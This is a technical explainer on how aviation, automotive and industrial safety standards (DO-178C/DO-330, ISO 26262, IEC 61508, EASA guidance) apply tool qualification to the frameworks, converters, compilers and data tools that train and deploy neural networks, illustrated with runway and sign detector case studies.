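# Assuring the software and hardware that train and run high-assurance AI models

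## From data to running model: the toolchain and the idea of tool qualification

Tool qualification is the process of gathering documented evidence that engineers can rely on a software tool for a stated use. It comes from industries such as civil aviation, where a hidden fault in a compiler or a test program could contribute to an accident. Developers of machine-learning models for aircraft, cars and other safety-critical products face the same problem with more tools. A model's toolchain is all the software and hardware that turns data and code into a running model, from the scripts that prepare the data to the system that delivers the answers. A fault anywhere in the toolchain can change what the model does, even if the developers' own code is correct.

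### One small network, stage by stage

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel worked through a case small enough to follow from end to end. Their hypothetical product detects airport signs in images from an aircraft's forward camera while the aircraft taxis. Its core is a neural network, a long calculation whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The network receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each (49,152 numbers) and returns the position and class (mandatory instruction or information) of every sign it finds.

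The first stage, the data pipeline, turned flight simulator scenes into labelled images. A script fetched the coordinates of signs at four airports, moved a virtual camera along plausible taxi paths, captured the frames and calculated a box around each sign. The team generated about 1,000 images, kept 500, and split these at random into 55% for training, 15% for tuning the settings and 30% for testing. The team also labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube by hand to add some real scenery.

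The training framework is the next piece of software. It takes in the pictures, a description of the network's structure and settings such as the learning rate, and produces the weights. On each pass through the training loop, the network computes its answers for a few pictures (13 in this case), a loss function turns the errors into one number, called the loss, and the framework works backwards through the calculation to find how the loss would change with each weight. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Dmitriev and colleagues used MATLAB's training tools; most developers use PyTorch or TensorFlow.

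The framework passes most of its arithmetic to other software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean on work from 2020 and 2021, describes these lower layers. A numerical library such as NVIDIA's cuDNN takes arrays of numbers and a requested operation, and returns the result. It often holds several implementations of the same operation and can search for the fastest. Below it, a driver passes the work to an accelerator, a chip that performs thousands of multiplications in parallel. Much of this is proprietary, and the open-source part is large. In April 2021, TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ source files.

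When training stops, the framework saves the weights to a file called a checkpoint. Dmitriev and colleagues stopped at this stage and tested on a PC. A network usually has to pass through several more tools before it can run on an aircraft's computer.

A format converter reads the checkpoint and the network's structure and writes both in a neutral format such as ONNX, which other programs can load. It also drops what only training needs, such as the operations for the backward calculation. Small differences between programs can cause errors in conversion. For example, the training framework and the software that will run the model may treat an image's edges differently in a convolution, the operation that slides a small grid of weights across the image.

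The quantizer converts 32-bit weights to numbers with fewer bits, often integers from −128 to 127, and a scale factor for converting them back. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.337 becomes the integer 7, which stands for 0.35. The quantizer may also need sample inputs to choose scales for the values inside the network. If the samples are unlike the pictures the aircraft will encounter, the scales will fit those values badly in flight.

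An ML compiler then translates the network into instructions for a specific chip, merging operations and computing constants in advance to save time. Finally, the inference engine loads the compiled network, takes a camera image and outputs signs and boxes. In the runway case, it has 100 milliseconds per image.

### What runs in the product and what only helps to make it

In aviation, software that runs in the product, such as an inference engine on an aircraft, is a component, and its developer must directly meet the objectives of DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Software that only helps to make or check the product, such as a training framework, is a tool, and the developer uses DO-330, the companion standard on tool qualification. The FAA accepts this pair of standards through *AC 20-115D* (2017), and EASA accepts it through *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance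 Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

Cima and colleagues sort the software around an airborne neural network by its role. The model code, purchased libraries, drivers and operating system are components, which run in the aircraft. The tools are the model compiler and the programs that lay out custom chips, which create the product, and the simulators and test programs that verify it. The same software can be both a tool and a component. A numerical library is part of a tool when it serves the training framework and a component when it runs on a graphics chip in the aircraft. NVIDIA documents an intermediate instruction set for its chips, but proprietary functions translate it into the instructions that the chip executes. If that translation happens when the product starts up, the compiler runs on board and is a component too.

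### How tools do harm, and when they need qualification

A tool can insert an error into the product, as when a converter changes how the network handles image edges. It can also fail to detect an existing error, as when a test script reports a pass even though the network missed a sign.

The data pipeline can both introduce an error and hide it. Dmitriev and colleagues examined why their network did worse on the test images than on the tuning images. One of the common causes was that their own image generator had drawn imprecise boxes around the signs. The generator supplied both the training set and the test set, so the same mistake could teach the network the wrong thing and make its wrong answers look right. The team found the problem by going through the failures one at a time.

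Most tool errors don't affect safety, though. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) lists the possible errors of a program that generates source code. If the program crashes, there is no product. If its output is malformed, the next tool rejects it. If the output contains wrong comments or unused data, the software still works. The only remaining error is output that departs from what the input specified in a way that no later step detects. For a neural network, slow code is harmless only if it meets the deadline, here 100 milliseconds.

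Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when two conditions are met: its use eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires, and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard sets out. TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026), from a company that sells compilers and debuggers, gives a borderline case: a debugger that a programmer uses informally may need no qualification, but it may need it once its recordings become evidence for certification. How much evidence qualification requires depends on the kind of harm the tool could do and how severe the consequences would be.

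A tool is therefore qualified for one specific application, and its user is fully responsible, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021). A vendor can still supply test suites and documents.

Developers can avoid qualifying a tool by checking what it produced, which is called output verification. Pothon points out that a developer who checks the output of an unqualified code generator earns credit only for those checks, and may not reduce later testing as the user of a qualified generator sometimes can. If another program does the checking, it can miss an error, so the developer must then consider whether that program needs to be qualified.

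### Tools that build AI, and AI-based tools

Where regulators' publications on AI state this rule, they are probably applying it to AI-based tools, which contain a model, such as a program that finds patterns in safety data. PyTorch is not such a tool, because it contains no model until a user builds one in it. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, wrote that AI-based tools may need no qualification where someone fully and independently verifies their outputs, and that otherwise the effort should match the risk. In EASA's work programme, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists AI-based tools separately from the agency's rulemaking on the trustworthiness of AI.

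The difference matters because the two kinds of tool raise different objections. Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk by an engineer at the software company Wind River, doubted that anyone could qualify an AI tool that writes tests from plain-language descriptions, because its results are probabilistic and qualification presumes predictable behaviour. He wanted a human in the loop until the standard changes. His objection is fair for a language model that writes tests, but much weaker for a training framework, whose individual operations have exact mathematical definitions. Standards writers have begun to address AI-based tools. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, cites an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools in the draft standard ISO 22440.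 Some tools belong to both groups. If a second neural network had drawn the boxes around the runway signs, it would have been an AI-based tool used to build AI, and both sets of questions would apply.

### Why learned weights strain the rule

Verifying a tool's output requires knowing what the output should be. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes the principle behind DO-178, which is that developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. For ordinary code, a reviewer can also check the compiler's output against the source. If a source file contains the expression 20 × 3 × 2, the reviewer can look for 120. But no document specifies the 4,000th weight of a sign detector, and two sound training runs from different random starting points will give it different values, though both networks may be good. Pothon's one harmful case,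 output that departs from what the input specified, is therefore hard even to define for training, where the input is a set of images and a training procedure.

Cima and colleagues reach an awkward position on this. The training environment produces something that ends up in the aircraft, so it could count as a tool that inserts errors, the class with the heaviest demands, and they concede that it might be impossible for such an environment to meet them. Their way out is to verify the finished network on the computer that will run it. They lean on results from learning theory, which limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. A classical version says that, with probability above 1 − δ, the gap is at most

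√( (d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of training examples and d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family of networks is. Nothing in the formula refers to the training software. If the network comes from the right family and does well on the data, it does not matter, in theory, which framework found the weights or whether the framework had bugs.

The argument is sound, but this formula gives no usable guarantee for a case like the runway signs. The dimension d grows with the number of weights, which usually runs to millions for a deep network, and the team had 275 training pictures. The evidence has to come from tests on fresh pictures instead, and they can prove only a modest amount. A network that got all 150 synthetic test pictures right would have shown, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 2% on pictures of the same kind. Even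 that assumes nobody had used the test pictures to improve the network, and the team did retrain it after studying its failures. An error that a faulty tool introduced in one rare situation could easily go undetected in such a test.

Another response is to change what counts as the specification. Dmitriev et al. treated the training images as part of the requirements and had colleagues review them for accuracy and consistency. They argue that a network can then meet the objectives for DAL D, the lowest aviation assurance level that has objectives. From DAL C upwards, they found objectives they could not yet satisfy, including analysis of how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. They acknowledge in their companion paper, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), that testing a model does not supply the missing link between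 requirements and weights.

### Correct tools that disagree

One might hope to check a tool by running the same network through a second one and comparing the answers. Computer arithmetic makes the comparison less simple than it sounds. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million lie 8 apart. Take the sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1:

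- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the exact value in the brackets is −99,999,999. The format cannot hold this number, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. Every addition in both lines is correct by the rules of the format, and the lines differ only in the order of the additions.

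Each output of a convolution with a 3-by-3 grid of weights is a sum of nine products, and a network computes a great many such sums. Libraries and compilers order the additions to suit the chip, and parallel hardware may change the order between runs, so a mismatch in the last digits does not prove a fault. The resulting rounding differences are normally tiny and change a classifier's prediction only when two classes score almost the same.

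So an engineer has to decide how closely the deployed network must match the tested one. Cima and colleagues set out progressively weaker conditions: identical outputs for every possible input, outputs within a small distance ε for every input, or agreement on average over the inputs the product will receive. If the outputs are identical, every property of the tested network carries over to the deployed one. Agreement on average is far easier to show, but the two networks may still differ greatly on a few inputs.

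### The assurance case

Developers need a way to show how evidence of such mixed strength fits together. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the sign detector, the smaller claims might be that the pictures represent the airports and weather it will meet, that the trained network finds at least 95% of the signs (the team's own requirement), and that the network on board behaves like the one the team tested. Tool qualification and output verification both supply evidence for such claims.

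How strong the evidence must be depends on the network's stated use. Dmitriev and colleagues imagined their network in three roles: reading signs aloud to a pilot, braking the aircraft when the pilot ignores a warning, and steering an aircraft with no pilot. The weights and tools could be the same in all three, but an assurance case that suffices for the first would be far too weak for the last.

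They also gave no evidence for the claim about the network on board, since they judged that moving a model onto its target computer was ordinary engineering and outside their study. Cima and colleagues argue instead that each conversion and optimization can significantly alter the outputs and invalidate guarantees established earlier. Theirs is the safer assumption, because a default setting in a converter or a badly chosen scale in a quantizer can change the outputs.

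## Classifying each tool and setting the rigour it needs

Once a team knows that a tool needs qualification, it must decide how much evidence to gather. Civil aviation, the car industry and the makers of industrial control equipment each have a scheme for this. All three schemes start from the harm a fault in the tool could do, but they differ in how much credit they give to later checks that might catch the fault.

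A network that finds runways is a better test case here than the sign reader because its developers planned for its conversion into an executable program. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the detector, which comes from Xwing, a company working on autonomous cargo aircraft. During the approach to landing, the network locates the runway's four corners in a camera image. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position from them and checks that the result is plausible. The team's hazard analysis put the detector at DAL C and allowed it to fail in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. The team trained it in PyTorch on 23,442 real and 5,000 synthetic images and held back 3,488 images from nine flights for the final test. They name NVIDIA's TensorRT, Apache TVM and ONNX as options for the conversion.

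Durand and colleagues describe their certification argument as tool-independent and do not rate the tools. The ratings below come from applying the standards to their set-up.

### Aviation: three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sorts tools by the way a fault in them could reach the aircraft:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. Compilers and code generators are the usual examples.
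- Criterion 2: the tool automates a verification task and could miss an error, and the team also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development work.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, and the team claims credit only for the task that the tool performs.

The criterion and the DAL of the airborne software together determine the TQL. TASKING sets out the combinations:

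| DAL of the software | Criterion 1 (could insert an error) | Criterion 2 (could miss an error and replaces other work) | Criterion 3 (could miss an error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Software at DAL E has no effect on safety, and its tools need no qualification.

Pothon (2013) explains the middle column in *DO-330/ED-215*. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, so that one layer catches what another misses. A program that checks source code against a coding standard earns credit for that one objective and falls under criterion 3. If a program instead proves that a piece of code never divides by zero, and the team cites the proof as a reason to skip some of the code's tests, the team has removed a layer. At DAL A or B, the program then needs TQL-4. A team that cannot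 gather the evidence for TQL-4 may still qualify the program at TQL-5 if it gives up the extra credit.

DO-178B, the previous edition, divided tools only into "development tools" and "verification tools". Some current projects still use these terms because the FAA lets companies with an established DO-178B process keep using it for new software, including for tool qualification, as long as the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced certified software at the same level or higher.

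DO-330 then sets the requirements for each TQL and divides the work between the tool's user and its developer. The user writes the Tool Operational Requirements, which describe what the project needs the tool to do, and installs and tests the tool in the environment where the team will use it. TQL-5 requires little more. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's clarification *DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), it does not require a separate Tool Qualification Plan. From TQL-4 upwards, the developer must also write requirements for the tool itself, describe its architecture in more detail and verify the tool against those requirements.

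Moving a large open-source tool from TQL-5 to TQL-4 adds a lot of work. Pothon points out that the operational requirements need to cover only the functions the user wants, whereas the tool requirements must describe every function in the tool. A team that uses 50 of PyTorch's operations could write operational requirements for those 50, but at TQL-4 somebody has to describe all the others too. If the supplier has not done so, DO-330 allows the applicant to fill the gaps in an off-the-shelf tool's documentation.

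### Rating the runway detector's tools

PyTorch produces weights that become part of the airborne software, so it falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-3 at DAL C. This assumes that the applicant treats training as part of software development, which not every applicant does.

DO-330 requires surprisingly little scrutiny of the numerical libraries underneath PyTorch at TQL-3. It has special objectives for external components, meaning software that a tool calls but its developer did not write. The check that the developer has correctly identified those components and their interfaces applies only at TQL-1 and TQL-2, and only TQL-1 requires tests of every function the tool uses from them. A team could therefore qualify PyTorch at TQL-3 while testing cuDNN, which does much of the arithmetic, only indirectly.

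The converter and the ML compiler also fall under criterion 1 and start at TQL-3, because their output ends up on board. The inference library runs on board, so it is a component and has no TQL.

The test harness runs the network on the 3,488 held-back images and calculates the scores. It could miss an error, for example by silently skipping images that it fails to load, which on its own puts it under criterion 3 and at TQL-5. But Durand and colleagues also use the scores to argue that the certification data and the items needed to rebuild the network (its structure, settings and weights) are enough, and that records of how the team trained it may matter less. An applicant who relies on this argument uses the harness to justify leaving out other work, which puts it under criterion 2. At DAL C the rating stays at TQL-5, but for a detector at DAL B it would rise to TQL-4.

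Independent checks can remove the need for these ratings. The converter needs no TQL if engineers verify the converted network, and the harness needs none if a colleague recalculates the scores with separate code.

Some applicants run two different tools, such as two converters, compare the results and present this as an alternative way to qualify both. Pothon disagrees, arguing that using two tools changes the development process, so the applicant has to reassess each tool against the criteria in its new role. In the runway case, the program that compares the two converted networks becomes a verification tool under criterion 3. The team would then qualify a short comparison program at TQL-5 instead of a converter at TQL-3, which looks worthwhile as long as the converters do not share a faulty component.

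### Why compilers usually escape

Compilers fit criterion 1, yet aviation projects seldom qualify them, because DO-178C requires testers to run the executable object code, which is the compiler's output. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* lists the objectives by level. At DAL C, the object code must comply with the high-level requirements (what the software has to do) and the low-level requirements (the detailed design that programmers turn into code). It must also cope with abnormal inputs and work on the target computer. These requirements don't come from the compiler's output, so a miscompilation that matters should make a test fail. Once the developer has verified the product successfully, DO-178C treats the compiler as acceptable for that product. This has raised more concern at DAL A, where Pothon recalls worries about object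 code that engineers could not trace back to the source.

The argument only partly holds for a neural network. DO-178C measures how thoroughly tests exercise the code, but a network's code is a few simple loops, and its behaviour comes from the weights. *Toward Certification* cites an experiment in which a single random input executed all of the code. A test suite with perfect coverage could therefore miss a miscompilation that affects only certain values.

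Unlike a training framework, a compiler for networks has an exact specification. The trained network is the detailed design, so testers can run it and the compiled version on the same images and compare the answers, a method known as back-to-back testing. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the sign reader, recommends this method, taken from the automotive standard, for the low-level objectives but does not carry it out. Like the original study, it does not cover deployment, and it addresses four object-code objectives by testing the trained model rather than the compiled code. An applicant who stopped there would have verified nothing that the compiler produced, so the compiler would again fall under criterion 1.

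Durand and colleagues come closer, since they calculate the final scores on the converted network. They accept quantization partly because the conversion is deterministic, but that adds little, since a deterministic converter repeats any mistake every time. Their argument therefore rests mainly on the scores, and an average score can hide a few images on which the converted network is badly wrong.

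### Lowering the rating through the design

A team can also lower the qualification level a tool needs by changing the product. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues raised their sign reader from DAL D to DAL C by running two networks with different structures side by side. One team member trained the first in MATLAB on scenes from the FlightGear simulator, and another trained the second in PyTorch on scenes from the X-Plane simulator. A monitor program compares the answers and marks the output as invalid if the networks name different signs or draw boxes that overlap too little. Because the comparison should catch a mistake by either network, each network needs only DAL D, while the system as a whole keeps DAL C. In DO-178C's table, the two training frameworks therefore need TQL-4 instead of TQL-3.

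The reduction depends on the two frameworks failing in different ways. The team requires different network structures, datasets, programming languages, people and onboard hardware. Its requirements don't cover the numerical libraries used in the two training runs, which may well be the same if both ran on NVIDIA chips.

The monitor is also lenient. It measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the team set the threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size pass even if they share slightly less than half their area, so the monitor would miss a training fault that moderately shifted one network's boxes.

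### The same tools in a car

Suppose a carmaker uses a similar network to detect lane edges for a steering assistant, and its hazard analysis assigns the function ASIL C. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the carmaker rates each tool in two steps.

Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if the engineers can argue that no malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection (TD) describes how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch such a malfunction: TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less. The two combine into the TCL:

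| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The ASIL plays no part in this table. It comes in afterwards, when the carmaker chooses how to qualify the tool. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 accepts four methods:

- increased confidence from use, which relies on records of the same tool doing the same kind of job, with its malfunctions systematically collected;
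- evaluation of the process by which the supplier developed the tool;
- validation of the tool, which means testing it against its requirements for the intended use and studying its malfunctions;
- development of the tool in accordance with a safety standard.

ISO 26262 recommends tool validation and development to a safety standard most strongly for TCL3 tools at ASIL C and D, and for TCL2 tools at ASIL D. In less demanding cases it favours confidence from use and evaluation of the supplier's process. Aviation is stricter. TASKING notes that DO-330 deals only with verification of the tool, project by project, and that a certificate from one of the German TÜV inspection bodies, though very helpful in the car industry, does not replace this verification.

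TCL measures how much a project relies on a tool, while TQL measures how rigorously the tool was developed. According to a guide to tool qualification on the Eclipse wiki, a high confidence requirement, such as TCL3, means that users trust the tool without verifying all of its results, and the supplier can justify that trust with a rigorous development process, such as one at TQL-1.

The automotive scheme rates some of the lane network's tools differently from the aviation scheme. The training framework, converter and compiler could all introduce errors, so they are TI2. If those errors would go unnoticed, the tools are also TD3 and therefore TCL3. The test harness is TCL3 under the same condition, because ISO 26262 puts a tool that could miss an error in the same impact class as one that could introduce it. The aviation scheme gives the harness its lightest rating.

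Stronger checks on a tool's output lower its TCL further. If the carmaker compares the converted network with the trained one on a few hundred images, it might claim medium confidence and TCL2, and at ASIL C a good record of use could then be enough to qualify the converter. If it compares them on many images chosen to cover difficult cases, it could argue for TD1, and the converter would need no qualification. TD1 is hard to defend for the training framework, because the only check on the weights is how well the network performs.

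| Tool | Aircraft at DAL C, output unchecked | Aircraft at DAL C, output checked | Car, output unchecked | Car, output thoroughly checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | TQL-3 | None, if the regulator accepts tests of the network as verification | TCL3 | Probably TCL2 |
| Converter | TQL-3 | None | TCL3 | TCL1 |
| ML compiler | TQL-3 | None | TCL3 | TCL1 |
| Test harness | TQL-5 | None | TCL3 | TCL1 |
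| Inference library on board | Part of the product | Part of the product | Part of the product | Part of the product |

To rely on confidence from use for PyTorch, the carmaker needs evidence about comparable uses and a specification that has not changed. Having a vast number of users is not enough, and PyTorch changes with every release.

### Industrial equipment: classes T1 to T3

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and several sectors have built their own standards on it. It sorts tools purely by what they do:

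- T1 tools produce nothing that could end up in the executable code, directly or indirectly. A text editor is an example.
- T2 tools support testing or verification. They could fail to reveal a defect but could not create one.
- T3 tools produce output that contributes to the executable code, as compilers do.

A camera that stops a machine when a person comes too close might contain a network much like the runway detector. The network's training framework, converter and compiler would be T3, and its test harness would be T2. IEC 61508 treats software that can influence the safety system at run time, such as the inference library, as part of that system.

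Part 3 of the standard requires the developer to have a specification or manual for each T2 and T3 tool, and to assess how far the project relies on the tool and how it could fail. For T3 tools, the developer also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification, from a history of successful use, validation or both. Where that evidence is missing, the developer must have effective measures to control failures that a fault in the tool could cause in the finished system.

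A converter therefore stays in class T3 even if its output is checked, but the check can serve as one of those measures and compensate for the missing evidence. This suits ML tools quite well, because an engineer can admit that nobody has shown PyTorch to conform to a full specification and then explain what would stop a PyTorch fault from hurting anyone. The standard gives much less guidance than DO-330 on how to produce the evidence, so TASKING suggests applying DO-330's principles for the most critical industrial uses.

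### Extending the criteria to data and training tools

Aviation's criteria fit the early stages of the toolchain badly. The image generator that drew imprecise boxes around the runway signs harmed the network, but criterion 1, read literally, does not cover it because its pictures were never loaded onto the aircraft. Criteria 2 and 3 do not cover it either, because it was not a verification tool when it made the training images.

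Training tools can also avoid qualification under DO-178C. In the workflow of *Toward Certification*, the team trains the network at system level, before the software life cycle begins, and hands it over as a finished design. PyTorch is then not a tool of the software life cycle, so the applicant can argue that the standard's criteria, and therefore TQL-3, do not apply.

*Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) compared the existing tool classes with the way engineers build ML systems and proposed extending the qualification criteria to tools that manage data and tools that train models. It considered both DO-330 and DO-200B, the standard for processing aeronautical data such as the navigation databases that guide aircraft. An earlier Xwing paper, *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, had proposed treating training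 data like aeronautical data.

*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) explains that an organisation shows compliance with DO-200B through requirements on data quality, processing and quality management, but that compliance does not establish anything about the data themselves. The standard covers what happens to data between their origin and their use. A faultless process can still deliver a navigation database with a wrongly surveyed beacon, or a set of runway images with none taken in fog.

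In the runway case, extended criteria would cover at least three pieces of software: the renderer that made the 5,000 synthetic images, the script that stops images of the same landing from appearing in both the training set and the test set, and the version-control program that calculates a digital fingerprint (a hash) of each file so that the team notices any alteration. To cover them, the criteria would have to count an error in the training data as an error in the airborne software, and a leak between the training and test sets as a failure to detect one.

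Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues want tool qualification to make up for ML developers' inability to trace requirements to weights or show meaningful test coverage. A developer who uses a qualified code generator can rely on it to translate the design faithfully into code, and need not justify every line it writes. Similarly, with qualified data and training tools, a developer could trace a requirement ("detect runways at dusk") to the images that express it, and rely on the tools to train the weights on those images as the training procedure prescribes.

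The comparison is limited because no reviewer can say what the correct weights are. Qualifying the training framework would show that the weights came from these images by this procedure, but not whether the network finds runways at dusk. The proposal could close only the part of the gap that comes from tools doing something other than what the engineers intended.

DataTrace, a program from the *Runway Sign Classifier* project, produces a matrix that links each requirement on the images, such as an airport, a kind of weather or a time of day, to the images with the matching tag. The project's engineers used this matrix to review whether their data met the requirements, so a fault in DataTrace could have hidden a gap in the data. In the published matrix, 552 images have a distance tag and the four times of day also add up to 552, but the four kinds of weather add up to only 480. At least 72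 images therefore appear without a weather tag, and the matrix does not show whether they lack one or the program missed it.

### Objections and take-up

Durand and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. They treat the network as a black box, like a piece of hardware. Many different networks could come from the same training data, so they argue that the particular network that flies needs certifying. They regard full records of training as good practice that may not be critical for certification. However, they require strict control of the test data, including a separate team that keeps it away from the developers. This requirement weakens the objection for data tools. If the black-box argument rests on an untouched test set, the software that guards and labels that set needs at least as much trust as the harness that calculates the scores.

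The case against qualifying training frameworks is stronger. Qualification checks a tool against its requirements, and nobody can test "produces a good network" on the tool alone. "Calculates the gradient of this loss to within this tolerance" is testable, but PyTorch would need a great many such requirements, and DO-330 requires a description of every function at TQL-4 and above. Under criterion 1, this would apply even for a DAL D network. Cima and colleagues had already conceded that a training environment might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, and extending the criteria does not make the tool easier to document.

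The proposal therefore looks most useful for data tools. They are often short scripts that the team wrote itself, so it can specify and test them with modest effort. Their faults are also the hardest to find by testing the network, as the imprecise boxes around the runway signs showed.

The proposal has had little take-up. Later in 2023, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues listed qualifying their data-traceability tools along the proposed lines as future work. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) cite the proposal in a certification scheme for DAL D, which they tested on a network that recognises military and civilian vehicles from the air. The scheme sets rigour by the system's criticality, its autonomy and the complexity of its model, but does not rate tools. Yet it relies on automated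 checks of dataset completeness, label accuracy and class balance. If nobody verifies the results, these checkers could miss errors in the way criterion 3 describes.

An applicant can use the extended criteria without waiting for a new standard. The FAA's circular describes one acceptable but not mandatory way to show compliance. EASA also accepts alternatives that ensure an equivalent level of software safety, but it has to approve them for each product. An answer that applies across products would have to come from the joint standard for AI in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, which Charrier expected to be published at the end of 2026.

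## What AI-specific rules and proposals ask of the toolchain

Most AI-specific instruments that apply to the toolchain are drafts, proposals or advice, and the few binding ones mostly require documentation and security. The joint aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983, for example, is still a draft. A European group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, is writing it with SAE International, and in October 2026 the group's web page gave 31 December 2026 as the target date. EASA has gone into the most detail about what it wants from a developer's tools.

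### The aviation standard in draft

The standard has slipped by at least half a year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, still gave June 2026 as the target. By then, SAE's first ballot had brought in about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had just opened the draft to public comment until mid-September. A companion report of worked examples has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so applicants will probably have the standard for six months before they see how its writers would apply it.

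Publication alone would give the standard no legal force. The FAA and EASA would have to accept it, as they accept DO-178C.

The seventh draft, which the slides describe, covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It also stops at DAL C. Xwing's runway detector, a supervised network at DAL C, just fits, but the team could not have used the standard if the hazard analysis had put the detector at DAL B. The draft also excludes information security, so the standard would not cover an attacker who tampers with the training software. EUROCAE plans a separate report on security.

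The draft defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, that the applicant treats as a single entity. In the runway case, the constituent would include the network and the code that prepares each camera image for it. It would not include PyTorch, although the draft sets objectives for the development process in which the team uses PyTorch. The committee describes its approach as performance-based and leaves the existing standards for software and electronic hardware in place.

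In one line of the slides, the committee treats supporting hardware, including graphics processors and memory, as random hardware. Engineers usually reserve this term for parts that break unpredictably at a known rate, and they deal with such parts by calculating failure rates and adding spares. A graphics chip can break this way, but a design flaw would produce the same wrong result in every copy of the chip, so two redundant chips would agree on it. If the final text keeps this treatment, applicants will need a separate argument for design flaws.

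### EASA's objectives, stage by stage

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance. It lists objectives for applicants and, for most objectives, an "anticipated means of compliance", which is EASA's current idea of what evidence would be enough. Many of the objectives concern tools, even where EASA does not use the word.

At the data stage, EASA asks applicants to trace every dataset back to its source and to show that each operation on the data is reproducible. Its list of possible errors includes those that people or tools introduce when they clean data. It also asks applicants to keep the datasets and all the tooling that transformed them under configuration management, recording versions, controlling changes and archiving everything. It does not ask them to qualify the data tools. The evidence comes from checking the data.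 Such checks would have been the right remedy for the image generator that drew imprecise boxes around the airport signs.

For training, the applicant has to identify the hardware and software of the training environment, the loss function, the method for setting the initial weights and the performance it expects. For the runway detector, identifying the hardware and software would probably mean naming the PyTorch release, the numerical libraries it uses and the graphics chips.

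The next objective is for the applicant to state what credit it seeks from its training set-up and to "qualify the environment accordingly". As in DO-178C, credit means whatever the applicant claims to have achieved by using the tool. EASA offers no anticipated means of compliance for this objective and specifies no qualification level.

How much work this creates depends on the applicant's argument. Durand and colleagues base theirs on the final test, so they could claim almost no credit from PyTorch and would have to qualify little of it. A team that followed the proposal of Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues would rely heavily on the framework, so it would claim much more credit and need much more evidence. It is unclear whether EASA would accept a claim of no credit for software that produced every weight in the network.

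EASA also wants evidence that training is reproducible in a statistical sense. If a family of models is too flexible, a small change in the training data can produce a very different network, so the applicant should resample the data, retrain and measure the spread. The applicant should also study the effect of random starting weights and labelling errors. None of this requires bitwise reproducibility, which means getting exactly the same bits when a computation is repeated. These tests would miss a framework bug that slightly damaged every training run, because the runs would still agree closely with each other.

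### Conversion and target hardware

Under EASA's approach, the applicant has to assess post-training changes that may affect the model's behaviour, such as quantization or pruning (removing weights), as part of training and validation, so that the tests of the learning process cover the altered network. Changes that should not affect behaviour can wait until implementation, but the applicant must then confirm that any effect is within tolerances it set in advance.

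One of EASA's examples of a harmless change is Winograd's method for convolutions, which uses fewer multiplications and more additions. For a 3-by-3 grid of weights, a common version computes four outputs with 16 multiplications instead of 36. The results are identical in exact arithmetic and differ by rounding in floating point. EASA's other example, the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers, is a weaker one because replacing 32-bit floating-point weights with short fixed-point ones is a form of quantization.

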